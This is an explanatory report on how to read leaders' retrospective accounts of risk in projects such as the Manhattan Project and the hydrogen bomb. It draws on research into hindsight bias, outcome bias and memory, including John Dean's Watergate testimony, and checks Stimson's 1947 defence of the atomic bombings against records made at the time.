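# What the leaders of risky technology projects say afterwards about risk, and how to read it

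## What leaders' accounts are and what they can show

A retrospective account is what a participant says about a past decision after learning how it turned out. People who ran large and dangerous technical programmes have left many such accounts in memoirs, interviews, testimony and articles. Readers turn to them to learn which dangers the leaders weighed before going ahead and which they missed or ignored. They seldom get a direct answer, because the leaders know the outcome, most have a reputation to protect, and some have signed agreements that oblige them to leave things out. Historians therefore compare these accounts with contemporaneous records, meaning the memos, letters, diaries, minutes and recordings that people made while the decision was still open.

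In this report, a leader is anyone with authority over a programme's direction, money or safety decisions. The richest material concerns the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Hans Bethe headed the theoretical division there. Edward Teller, who also worked at Los Alamos, later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion ignites a much larger fusion one. Veterans of the weapons programmes later argued in public about the arms race and nuclear testing.

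When President Kennedy approved a Moon landing in spring 1961, the United States had, by NASA's count, 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight. James Webb led the agency through most of Apollo, the Moon landing programme, and his successors ran the Space Shuttle, a reusable craft on which two crews died, in 1986 and 2003. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, helped to organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set terms for splicing genes between organisms. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the rules that let separate computer networks join into the internet. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis co-founded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Their industry is still building its technology, so they talk about risk before anyone knows the outcome.

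### Why anyone asks the leaders

Often there is no written record. Groves wrote in his memoir, in a passage quoted by Winter (2018), that he briefed officers himself on the background to highly secret missions and sent them off with few or no documents. He also sent few written reports to his superiors. In a 1960s interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff, available from Voices of the Manhattan Project as *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he said he reported to the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, in December 1942 and then not again until August 1943. He thought there had been about four written reports in the whole war. He wrote the August one in a hurry because he had heard that Roosevelt and Churchill were about to meet in Quebec. Marshall had it put in a safe, remarking that it was probably too late.

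Some of the records that do exist are the leader's own work. A small Military Policy Committee supervised Groves, and he kept its minutes, writing them up afterwards. He recalled that the minutes at first listed what the committee had decided, but gradually came to list mostly decisions that he had reported to it. *Manhattan District History, Written Circa Late 1940s* (The Black Vault, 2020) notes that he also commissioned the project's official history in late 1944. The minutes and the history are therefore only partly independent checks on his memoir.

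Leaders also describe their reasons, which they may never have shared with anyone else. In another part of the same series, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves said that in December 1942 he told Marshall there was a 95 per cent chance of an eventual bomb and about a 60 per cent chance of one in time for the war. Percival Keith, who led the engineering of one of the uranium plants, told him the odds were worse. Groves added that he never let anyone know what he felt about the prospects. If that is true, nobody else can confirm what he felt. The figures are round numbers that he recalled after twenty-two years, so they deserve only limited trust.

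Subordinates cannot fill the gap, because Groves deliberately limited what they knew. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025) reproduces extracts from the foreword and opening pages of his memoir, where he wrote that each member of the project understood his own part "and nothing more". A chemist might know exactly how one process could fail but not know whether anyone had weighed that failure against the rest of the programme.

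### The kinds of account

Leaders write memoirs for the public and for posterity, usually long after the events. Groves published *Now It Can Be Told* in 1962, some twenty years after he took charge. He told Groueff that he dictated the first draft without looking anything up, then checked dates and names and found he was wrong on only two points. That is his own account of how accurate his memory was, and it covers only what he thought to check. The leader also decides what goes into a memoir, the publisher may trim it, and the government may want cuts if the leader once held a security clearance.

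Secrecy also makes it harder for people who might correct a memoir to do so. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, Teller claimed sole credit for the idea of compressing the hydrogen bomb's fuel by implosion. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his co-author on the 1951 report that proposed the method, objected in a letter to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, but the letter was classified Secret. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) includes the letter and a remark by the physicist Kenneth Ford, who knew both men, that Ulam's own date for the idea is almost surely a month too early.

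An oral history is a recorded interview about past events, made and kept as a historical source. Both the interviewer and the narrator shape it, and the narrator has a good deal of control afterwards. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the options for review include letting narrators delete or restrict passages, close the interview until a set date, or refuse to release it. Groves tried to restrict a passage during his interview with Groueff. While saying that Marshall and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had grown tired of one of their scientific advisers, he broke off to say "this you cannot put in", but the remark is still in the transcript. Groueff was gathering material for a book, and Groves coached him on how to word the credit for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Groueff was also an admiring questioner. When he told Groves that his nerves were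 very solid, Groves said yes, but agreeing with a compliment is weak evidence that it was true.

Boards and committees take sworn testimony to help them make a decision, and their members and lawyers choose the questions. Oppenheimer's best-known statements about the hydrogen bomb come from a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, so his views on the weapon's dangers came up as evidence about his loyalty and judgement. He testified four and a half years after the events, but the board had the advisory report that he and his colleagues had written in October 1949, and he read parts of it into the record. This made it harder for him than for a memoirist to depart from what he had written at the time. However, his lawyers lacked clearances, and *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) shows them leaving the room when testimony turned to classified matters.

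At this hearing he said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He was guessing how his committee would have advised in 1949 if it had known about the much better design of 1951, and he said he was not at all sure that his colleagues would agree. People often quote the line as a confession about how scientists treat risk, which leaves out this context.

The witnesses had testified behind closed doors, but the Commission published the 992-page transcript that June, with asterisks in place of classified passages. The Department of Energy put the full text online in 2014 in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, with a separate volume listing every deletion. Even a transcript of sworn testimony can contain errors. This one quotes Oppenheimer as saying that you can't make an "anomalous rise" twice, but according to a historian cited in the Federation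 of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, he said "omelet".

Official articles tend to come sooner, while the public is still arguing. An institution or a group of colleagues may do much of the writing, as happened with the 1947 magazine article published under Stimson's name to defend the atomic bombings. Everyone who sees the draft can also cut parts of it.

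At least one speaker on a secret recording does not know he is creating a source. Kennedy secretly taped a meeting with Webb in November 1962 at which he said he was "not that interested in space". Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* points out that the transcript puts this remark back in context. Whoever holds the tapes decides what to release and when. The JFK Library opened its first presidential recordings in 1983 and still had about 30 hours of meetings to review 28 years later (JFK Library, 2011). A tape of people making a decision is a contemporaneous record, but a tape of people discussing what they did years before is a retrospective account that they never agreed to give, as with the British recordings of captured German physicists at Farm Hall in 1945.

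### Security review: the Ford memoir

Readers rarely find out what a security review removed from a memoir, because most authors comply. Ford, who was never a leader but joined the hydrogen bomb effort in 1950 as a 24-year-old graduate student, did not comply. In 2014 he submitted the manuscript of *Building the H Bomb* for review at the suggestion of a historian at the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrets. He described what followed in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015). He sent the text in July, met officials in September, and in November received a list of 60 passages to remove, about a tenth of the book. He answered every item in December. By January the two sides had nothing left to discuss, and he went ahead with publication.

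He answered that some passages dealt with events from before or after he held a clearance, and that other people with clearances had already published some of the rest. The department wanted him to drop the dimensions of Mike, the first hydrogen device, although Los Alamos had given him an unclassified photograph of it with a person and a Jeep alongside for scale. He offered small changes, such as replacing "in fact" with "reportedly" for the yields of two tests, according to a New York Times report that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hydrogen bomb physicist's book runs afoul of energy department*. An official had warned him that his discussion of design would encourage countries trying to build such weapons.

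How much force lay behind the list is debatable. The Times wrote of a federal order, and Ford called it a request that was really an instruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* emphasizes that the department neither compelled him nor tried to stop the book, whereas in 1979 the government had won an injunction against a magazine article on the same subject. But anyone with access to atomic secrets signs an agreement that threatens criminal penalties and the loss of royalties. An author less stubborn than Ford, or with more to lose, would probably have made the cuts.

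In *H-bomb headaches*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains why the department cared about material that anyone could find in a library. He compares the case with a 1950 article in *Scientific American*, in which Bethe wrote that a hydrogen bomb would seem to need tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen. The Commission made Bethe take this out, even though an outsider had printed much the same in the magazine a month earlier. The outsider was speculating, but a foreign reader could infer from Bethe's statement that Los Alamos had looked for an easier way and not found one.

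So a reviewer may cut a sentence because of who wrote it, and leaders' sentences reveal the most. A leader's moral and political views will usually get through review. The department objected to Ford's physics, but the reported dispute did not involve his opinion that the world was safer because the United States got the bomb first. Reviewers are more likely to cut passages about technical hazards, since an author can hardly explain how a bomb might go off by accident without describing the bomb. If a cleared author's memoir doesn't mention such a hazard, that is poor evidence that nobody thought of it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History holds a memo on the danger of accidental detonations that the physicist Norman Ramsey sent to Oppenheimer on 9 July 1945, a week before the first atomic test. Ramsey wrote that the project's Weapons Committee had discussed the danger at some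 length.

### What can happen to a risk

Ramsey's memo establishes that someone raised the danger. What the leaders then did about it is a separate matter, and there are four possibilities.

A risk is *raised and acted on* if leaders discuss it and give up money, time or performance to reduce it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a power cut of even a second would shut down the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium, for seventy days. Groves told Groueff that he did not believe this, but he built an elaborate electrical supply anyway because competent people did.

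A risk is *raised and accepted* if leaders discuss it, understand roughly what could go wrong, and go ahead. Before the 1944 landings in France, there was concern that the Germans might spray radioactive waste on the roads. The Marshall Foundation (2023) quotes a spoken recollection, apparently by Groves, in which Marshall remarks that they are taking quite a chance and is told that the alternative is to call off the invasion.

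A risk is *raised and set aside* if somebody brings it up and it drops out of discussion without anyone examining it properly. It is *never raised* if it does not reach the people in charge.

A risk counts as weighed if leaders acted on it or accepted it, even if they judged it badly. It counts as neglected if people could have foreseen it at the time but leaders set it aside or never heard about it.

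How a danger should be classified can depend on whose position one considers. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and its members added moral and political objections in two annexes. Oppenheimer testified that in the committee's later reports those issues were "never again mentioned". From the committee's position, that looks like a risk set aside. But Truman had ordered the work to go forward in January 1950, after his advisers had openly disagreed, so from the White House it may have been a risk accepted. Similarly, Marshall heard nothing from Groves for eight months while the project could not make a working barrier, the porous membrane on which the diffusion plant depended. Groves knew about the trouble and, by his own account, made nearly all the major decisions on the barrier himself, but he saw no reason to tell Marshall. For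 Marshall the risk had never been raised, and Groves said later that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports.

The hardest distinction to make is between a neglected risk and one that nobody could have foreseen. Hindsight bias, which makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was, tempts readers to see neglect everywhere, while leaders have an obvious interest in saying that no one could have known. A fair test is whether the knowledge existed at the time and those in charge could have obtained it. Groves told Groueff about a case from the 1930s that counts as neglect by this test. Engineers designing the gates of the Fort Peck dam had never gone to look at the similar gates at Boulder Dam. Groves went, saw that the Fort Peck design would vibrate until it failed, and telephoned to stop the specifications from going out. The story flatters Groves, and he may have embellished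 it over the years. But by his account the designers neglected the danger, because they could have learned of it by asking.

Sometimes people can foresee the kind of error but not its size. Ford's group at Princeton calculated in advance how powerful Mike would be, and its prediction was 30 per cent below the actual yield. Anyone could have foreseen that a first calculation for a new kind of device might be far off, though not by how much. A leader who set safety distances as though the prediction were exact would have been neglecting a risk, however the test turned out.

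## How memory and motive alter an account of risk

A leader looking back on a risky decision can't easily set aside what happened next, and neither can a reader trying to decide whether the danger was foreseeable. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgements, and management researchers have studied how executives explain good and bad results. Most of this work used students or company reports, so applying it to a retired general's memoirs needs some justification.

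### Hindsight bias

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias come from a doctoral dissertation at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them. One group of students estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that gave one of these as the true outcome. The sentence was false for three of those groups.

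Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an engineer's warning that reached a manager among forty other memos may stand out in memory once the part it concerned has failed.

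Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome. So people overestimate others' foresight about as much as their own, and a reader of memoirs can make the same mistake about a leader. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalled that his work owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor. She had shown how hindsight led people to blame the navy's commander for missing signals that were hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

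Unlike the people in those experiments, who imagined what they would have thought, memoirists try to remember what they did think. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this kind of memory directly in *I Knew It Would Happen*. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they had Israeli students estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

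Some of these changes were large. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event a 10 per cent chance, and later thought it had happened, remembered giving it nearly 60 per cent. As far as the students knew, a tenth of the events they had given no chance at all did happen, but hardly any of these surprises appeared in their remembered forecasts.

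After a disaster, then, hindsight bias should make leaders remember having been more worried than they were. There is much weaker evidence that, after a success, they remember the danger as having seemed smaller than it did. Only 57 per cent of the students remembered giving lower figures than they had for events they thought had not happened, which is not reliably more than half. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people pay less attention to things that don't happen. They also thought the trips might be a special case, because observers had expected more from them and may have remembered their surprise at how little came of them.

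After a project succeeds, however, its leader may remember having been more confident of success than he was. Groves recalled telling Marshall in 1942 that the chance of having a bomb in time for the war was 60 per cent. The bomb was ready in time, and if hindsight bias affected his memory, the figure he gave Marshall was probably lower.

Hindsight bias is a real tendency across many people, but the effect is too small to prove that any one memoirist has it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear bias of 0.60 standard deviations, but two more recent attempts failed. Two older surveys of the literature are more informative than any single attempt. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found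 a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about a third of a standard deviation. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) drew on 95 studies and found a similar average of 0.39 standard deviations.

Leaders can have the bias without meaning to deceive. Fischhoff thought that people fit an outcome into everything else they know about the event so quickly that they don't notice. Later work has mostly supported him. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham judged that the bias came mainly from how people think rather than what they want, and *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) traced it to ordinary learning. Motive may still play some part. Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) describe a proposal that, after something goes wrong, people revise their sense of how foreseeable or inevitable it was to soften their disappointment.

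### Outcome bias

People judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died.

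The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something more, so in another experiment Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated the choice 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won it. A leader who pays for a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can likewise expect people to rate the decision lower than if the precaution had been needed.

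Believing that outcomes shouldn't count did little to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it persisted among people who thought that outcomes should not matter.

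Outcome bias affects whether a risk seems to have been worth taking. A leader may remember the odds correctly and still call the decision sound because it succeeded, or reckless because it failed. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report that outcome and hindsight effects on how people evaluate decisions are independent. A record made at the time can therefore show what odds a leader was given, which corrects for hindsight bias but not for outcome bias.

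Baron and Hershey allowed that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge knows little else. If all one knows is that a space shuttle was lost, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision somewhere. They added that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. An inquiry collects memos and questions witnesses while they can still contradict one another, and a leader whose gamble succeeded seldom faces one. As a result, the accounts that most need checking are often those with the least recorded evidence to check them against.

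### What John Dean remembered

Leaders seldom describe a risk as a number, and are more likely to describe a conversation in which somebody warned them or they warned somebody else. The best-known test of such memories concerns John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel. In June 1973 he told a Senate committee about the cover-up of the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. His opening statement ran to 245 pages. He had no diary or notes, and had used newspaper cuttings to remind himself what he was doing at each point. The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in his office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared what Dean had said about two meetings with the transcripts.

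The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon began by praising his work, that he replied that others had done harder things, and that he warned Nixon the matter might one day start to unravel. None of this is in the transcript of the opening. Later in the meeting Dean reassured Nixon, predicting that in the 54 days before the election "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did eventually compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean had forgotten that.

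Neisser did not think Dean was lying, because the real conversation incriminated Nixon just as badly as the one Dean described. He thought Dean remembered the meeting as it should have gone. The most telling error for the study of risk is that Dean remembered warning Nixon when he had reassured him. By the time Dean testified, the cover-up had collapsed and he wished he had spoken up.

He remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better. At that meeting he told Nixon that there was a cancer close to the presidency, and his account of the first hour was accurate in substance. But he had prepared that hour as a report and did most of the talking, and Neisser supposed that he had gone over it in his mind many times since. Even then, he improved his account by telling the senators he had said that the cancer would kill the president if it was not removed, which he had not said.

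Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, joined them after an hour, and Dean remembered almost nothing of the rest of the meeting. On the tape, Nixon repeatedly brings up finding a million dollars to pay the burglars. Dean remembered these remarks but placed them in a meeting eight days earlier, whose transcript doesn't contain them. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote him saying that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair as he spoke. Nixon may well have done so at some point, but remembering it vividly didn't help Dean place it on the right day.

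Neisser concluded that Dean's memory even for the gist of conversations was poor, except where he had rehearsed it or heard it repeatedly, though summaries of this study sometimes suggest that he lost only the wording. Dean got the general situation right. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the people Dean named were in it. Neisser proposed that a memory of this kind looks like a single event but stands for a series of similar ones.

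A leader who says that his staff worried for months about a valve deserves more trust than one who says that he raised the valve with the director on a particular Tuesday. But deciding whether a risk was weighed or neglected often depends on knowing whether a specific conversation like that took place. Months of worry among staff don't show that anyone with authority heard about the valve and made a decision.

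Questioning may not make an account more accurate either. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first hedged and admitted that he could not recall a particular phrase. As Baker kept on, Dean grew more definite and repeatedly insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thought the cross-examination may have made Dean look more credible. An interviewer who keeps asking a retired official for the precise words of a warning could also get a confident but inaccurate answer.

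### Credit, blame and past choices

Self-serving attribution means crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on circumstances. Companies' annual reports are convenient for studying it, because executives have to explain both good and bad years to shareholders. *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) notes that research on these reports had repeatedly found managers taking credit for good results. Researchers disagreed about the reason. Managers may be trying to impress shareholders, or they may sincerely expect their plans to work and so look for an outside cause when one fails. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) reports some evidence for each explanation, drawn from annual reports.

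If executives are knowingly misleading investors, they may be franker in a diary or a closed interview, but if they believe what they write, a private source will contain the same error.

Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied the reasons that chief executives gave for their firms' performance over 18 years, and compared firms with steady results to firms with unstable ones. Managers of the unstable firms took more responsibility for both good and bad results than managers of the stable firms did, and they seemed reluctant to blame poor results on events that nobody could control. Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers lacked real control over what happened and wanted to look as if they had it.

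Historians give extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that harms the speaker's reputation or position. Salancik and Meindl's finding is a reason to ask what the speaker's interest is. A programme head who says "that was my responsibility" after an accident may seem less competent but more honest and more in command. He also implies that somebody controlled the technology, which helps if he wants the programme to continue.

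Memory can also favour the choices people have already made. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash, such as "I am a careful person" and "I approved the design that killed them". According to the theory, people relieve the discomfort by changing whichever belief is easier to change. A leader who cannot undo the approval may come to believe that the warnings were vague or that the alternatives were worse. This can lead to self-justification, which means describing the past, knowingly or not, so that one's own choices look right or unavoidable. Psychologists still dispute how reliably the classic experiments produce the effect, so the theory is a better reason to check a claim than to reject it.

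Leaders can relieve dissonance by playing down the danger they accepted or by exaggerating the danger they avoided. Critics say Stimson did the second when he wrote in 1947 that invading Japan might have caused over a million American casualties. A reader who looks only at what a leader says about the weapon would miss this kind of exaggeration, because it concerns what would have happened without the weapon.

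### When the effects pull in opposite directions

After a success, leaders' accounts can err in at least two directions, so a reader can't apply one correction to all of them. A leader who wants to seem prudent will describe a modest risk that the team had under control. One who wants to seem brave, or whose reputation rests on having done something nearly impossible, will describe long odds. Groves had both reputations to think about. His remark to an interviewer that the engineer Percival Keith was gloomier than he was about the odds makes him look bold and the outcome more impressive. Hindsight bias would have raised the odds of success he remembered and a taste for drama would have lowered them, but nobody can tell from the interview alone which was stronger.

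The same leader may do both, depending on the audience. Talking about long odds suits a speech at a reunion better than testimony to a committee that is deciding whether to pay for the next programme.

After a disaster the conflict is sharper, because hindsight makes the danger look obvious to the leader, who has the strongest motive to believe it was unforeseeable. Yakoubian and Spaniol distinguish two beliefs that help explain how one person can feel both pressures. Inevitability is the belief that events were bound to turn out as they did, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted them. A leader who holds the first and denies the second may say that a new technology was bound to have an accident sooner or later, but that nobody could have predicted this one. Neither statement implies that he was at fault, and he could make both whether or not anyone had examined the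 part that failed.

Guilt can also mislead a reader. A leader who says "we should have seen it" may be candid, as most people assume, but may also be remembering a warning as clearer than it was. Fischhoff's students similarly believed that they would have seen outcomes coming when people in the same position had not. A historian who accepts a mistaken confession would record ordinary uncertainty as a neglected risk. The confession is more useful if it includes details that can be checked, such as who brought the warning and what happened to it.

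Colleagues at the same meeting can face opposite pressures on what they remember. The engineer who had doubts will tend to remember expressing them clearly, while the manager who overruled him will tend to remember hearing something vague. Dean's testimony is a reason not to automatically believe the one who says he gave the warning.

### Executives, decades later

The people in the experiments were in a very different position from the leaders who wrote memoirs. Fischhoff's students had no part in the Gurkha war and no reputation at stake, whereas Groves knew his project better than anyone and talked about it for the rest of his life. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the size of hindsight bias varied with people's familiarity with the task, so figures from students can't simply be applied to an expert, for example by subtracting 10.8 points from a leader's remembered 60 per cent.

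There are some reasons to expect the same direction, though. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the Nixon trips experiment to professional analysts and remarked, from experience rather than measurement, that they rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events. Age may also strengthen the bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) reports that elderly people are more prone to hindsight bias, and leaders tend to write their memoirs late in life.

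*Autobiographical misremembering* surveyed people's memories over decades, asking about public events and names from as far back as the 1930s. Some of their errors came from rebuilding a memory around a general theme, much as Dean had done. But these were members of the public recalling the news, which is very different from a director recalling his own decision.

Some of this evidence also gives reason to trust memoirists more. Dean misreported what people said, but he was right about what they were doing, and the courts confirmed it by sending the senior men he had named to prison. Neisser guessed that Dean's vanity and the occasion had exaggerated his errors, and that a more detached person might have reported more accurately. In the Nixon trips study, taking all the events together, people's typical remembered forecasts rose almost in step with their original ones, so people broadly remembered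 which events they had thought more or less likely. A leader's ranking of the dangers may therefore be more reliable than the odds he gives for them.

Memoirists also have advantages over witnesses and experimental subjects. They have time, and often their own papers, and some former colleagues will complain if the book is wrong. Much of what leaders describe is the sort of thing Dean remembered well, such as a worry that came up week after week or a briefing they gave many times.

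These are good arguments for believing a memoir about the general character of a programme, but they help less with particular decisions. Rehearsal preserved Dean's report of 21 March, but also his errors. When Baker questioned him about the September meeting, Dean began "As I tried to describe in my statement" and repeated almost the same inaccurate account. A leader who has told a story for thirty years may likewise tell it very consistently without it being any more accurate.

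Consulting records can also make it unclear whether a leader is drawing on memory or on the records. By 2014 Dean had listened to thousands of hours of Nixon's tapes, and he said on The Diane Rehm Show (*John Dean Nixon Defense What He Knew and When He Knew It*, 2014) that he now understood Watergate better than when he was in the middle of it. He was probably right, but much of what he knew by then came from the recordings, so his agreement with them could no longer count as independent support.

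## Checking an account against records made at the time

Neisser could test John Dean's memory because Nixon had taped their conversations. Readers of other accounts seldom have a tape, but they can often find a memo, a diary or a set of minutes. The comparison goes better if they work through it in a fixed order:

1. Date the claim, and note what the leader knew by then and who was criticising him.
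2. Find its earliest version, since later tellings often copy earlier ones.
3. Find out who drafted it, and what they hoped it would achieve.
4. Look for a contemporaneous record, preferably one that the leader did not write.
5. List what the account adds to the record, drops from it or enlarges.
6. Decide whether the leaders acted on the risk, accepted it, set it aside or never heard about it.

Readers often don't ask who drafted an account, because they assume it was the person named at the top. They are also tempted to classify the risk too early, when they have only the leader's own description of what happened.

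### Stimson's defence of the atomic bombings

As secretary of war, Henry Stimson answered directly to the president for the atomic project from May 1943. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, he promised readers of *Harper's Magazine* an "exact description of our thoughts and actions", based on the records and his own clear recollection. The article came out in February 1947, eighteen months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then he knew that Japan had surrendered within days of the second bomb. The American public had also begun to read about the victims in John Hersey's report on six survivors, which filled a whole issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946.

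Before Stimson's article appeared, the physicist Karl Compton had argued in the *Atlantic Monthly* in December 1946 that the bomb had saved lives. Compton had sat on the Interim Committee that advised Stimson on using the bomb, and Stimson cited him in a footnote. In History News Network's *Why Americans Have Been Duped over the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, a fierce attack on Stimson's article, Paul Ham quotes Compton as estimating the number of lives saved at perhaps "several millions". According to the historian Peter Kuznick, Truman at first emphasised revenge for Pearl Harbor as the reason for using the bomb, and he and others only later stressed the Americans who would have died in an invasion.

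Greg Mitchell describes how the article came about in Mother Jones' *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima’s Horror* (2020). James Conant, the president of Harvard and another member of the Interim Committee, was alarmed by Hersey's report and by a critical editorial in the *Saturday Review*. He wrote to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's former assistant, asking for a "statement of fact" from someone with great authority, and listed the points it should make. Stimson agreed to put his name to it, and Bundy's son McGeorge did much of the writing. McGeorge collected rough drafts from his father, Groves and two other people. Conant then went over the combined version and wrote a passage explaining why a harmless demonstration of the bomb would not have worked. Ham says Groves and several officials edited the draft, while Mitchell says Groves supplied one of his own, but both agree that the general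 who built the bomb helped write the case for having used it.

The people involved were open with one another about their purpose. *Hiroshima as Politics and History* (Sherwin, 1995) quotes a letter in which Stimson told Truman that he wanted partly to satisfy the doubts of "educators and historians". Conant told Stimson after publication that unchecked criticism of the bombings would have weakened the country's military position, because the Russians had to believe that America would use the bomb again. Stimson also told a friend that he had rarely felt "so much doubt at the last minute" about a paper.

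Several people with a shared interest chose what went into the article, so it is not simply Stimson's own memory, even though it is written in the first person. A political motive doesn't make it false.

### A million casualties

Stimson wrote that he "was informed" that invading Japan might cause "over a million casualties, to American forces alone". Casualties include the wounded and missing as well as the dead, and he gave no separate figure for deaths. The estimate covered the whole campaign, which he expected to last until at least late 1946. He also reprinted the memorandum on Japan he had sent Truman on 2 July 1945, in which he warned of a "very long, costly, and arduous struggle" but gave no number.

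Military planners had estimated casualties two weeks earlier. The Joint War Plans Committee's *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (1945), dated 15 June and meant for a meeting between Truman and his military chiefs, gave its highest estimate for a plan to take the southern island of Kyushu and then the plain around Tokyo. The estimate was 46,000 killed, 170,000 wounded and 4,000 missing, or 220,000 casualties in all.

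*Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records that on 18 June the chiefs gave Truman comparisons with earlier battles rather than a total casualty estimate. They told him they had reason to believe that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu would not exceed those in the battle for Luzon in the Philippines, where the Americans had suffered 31,000. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, objected that Okinawa was a better guide, and that casualties there had reached 35 per cent.

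Nobody in the minutes converts this percentage into a number of men. Friar Musings' *An Olympic Decision* (2025) applies it to a force of 767,000 and gets 268,450, about two and a half times what the planners expected for Kyushu. But in his diary for the same day, Leahy wrote that Marshall expected at most 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops, and 35 per cent of 190,000 is 66,500. Leahy's rate therefore gives a figure either close to Marshall's or about four times as high, depending on which troops it applies to.

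Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, has long argued that the figure of half a million lives saved by the atomic bombs was invented after the war. *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, gives Bernstein's own estimate as 40,000 to 50,000 deaths, and perhaps as few as 20,000. In a letter to *Physics Today*, he complained that the higher figure had kept many people from considering alternatives to the bomb.

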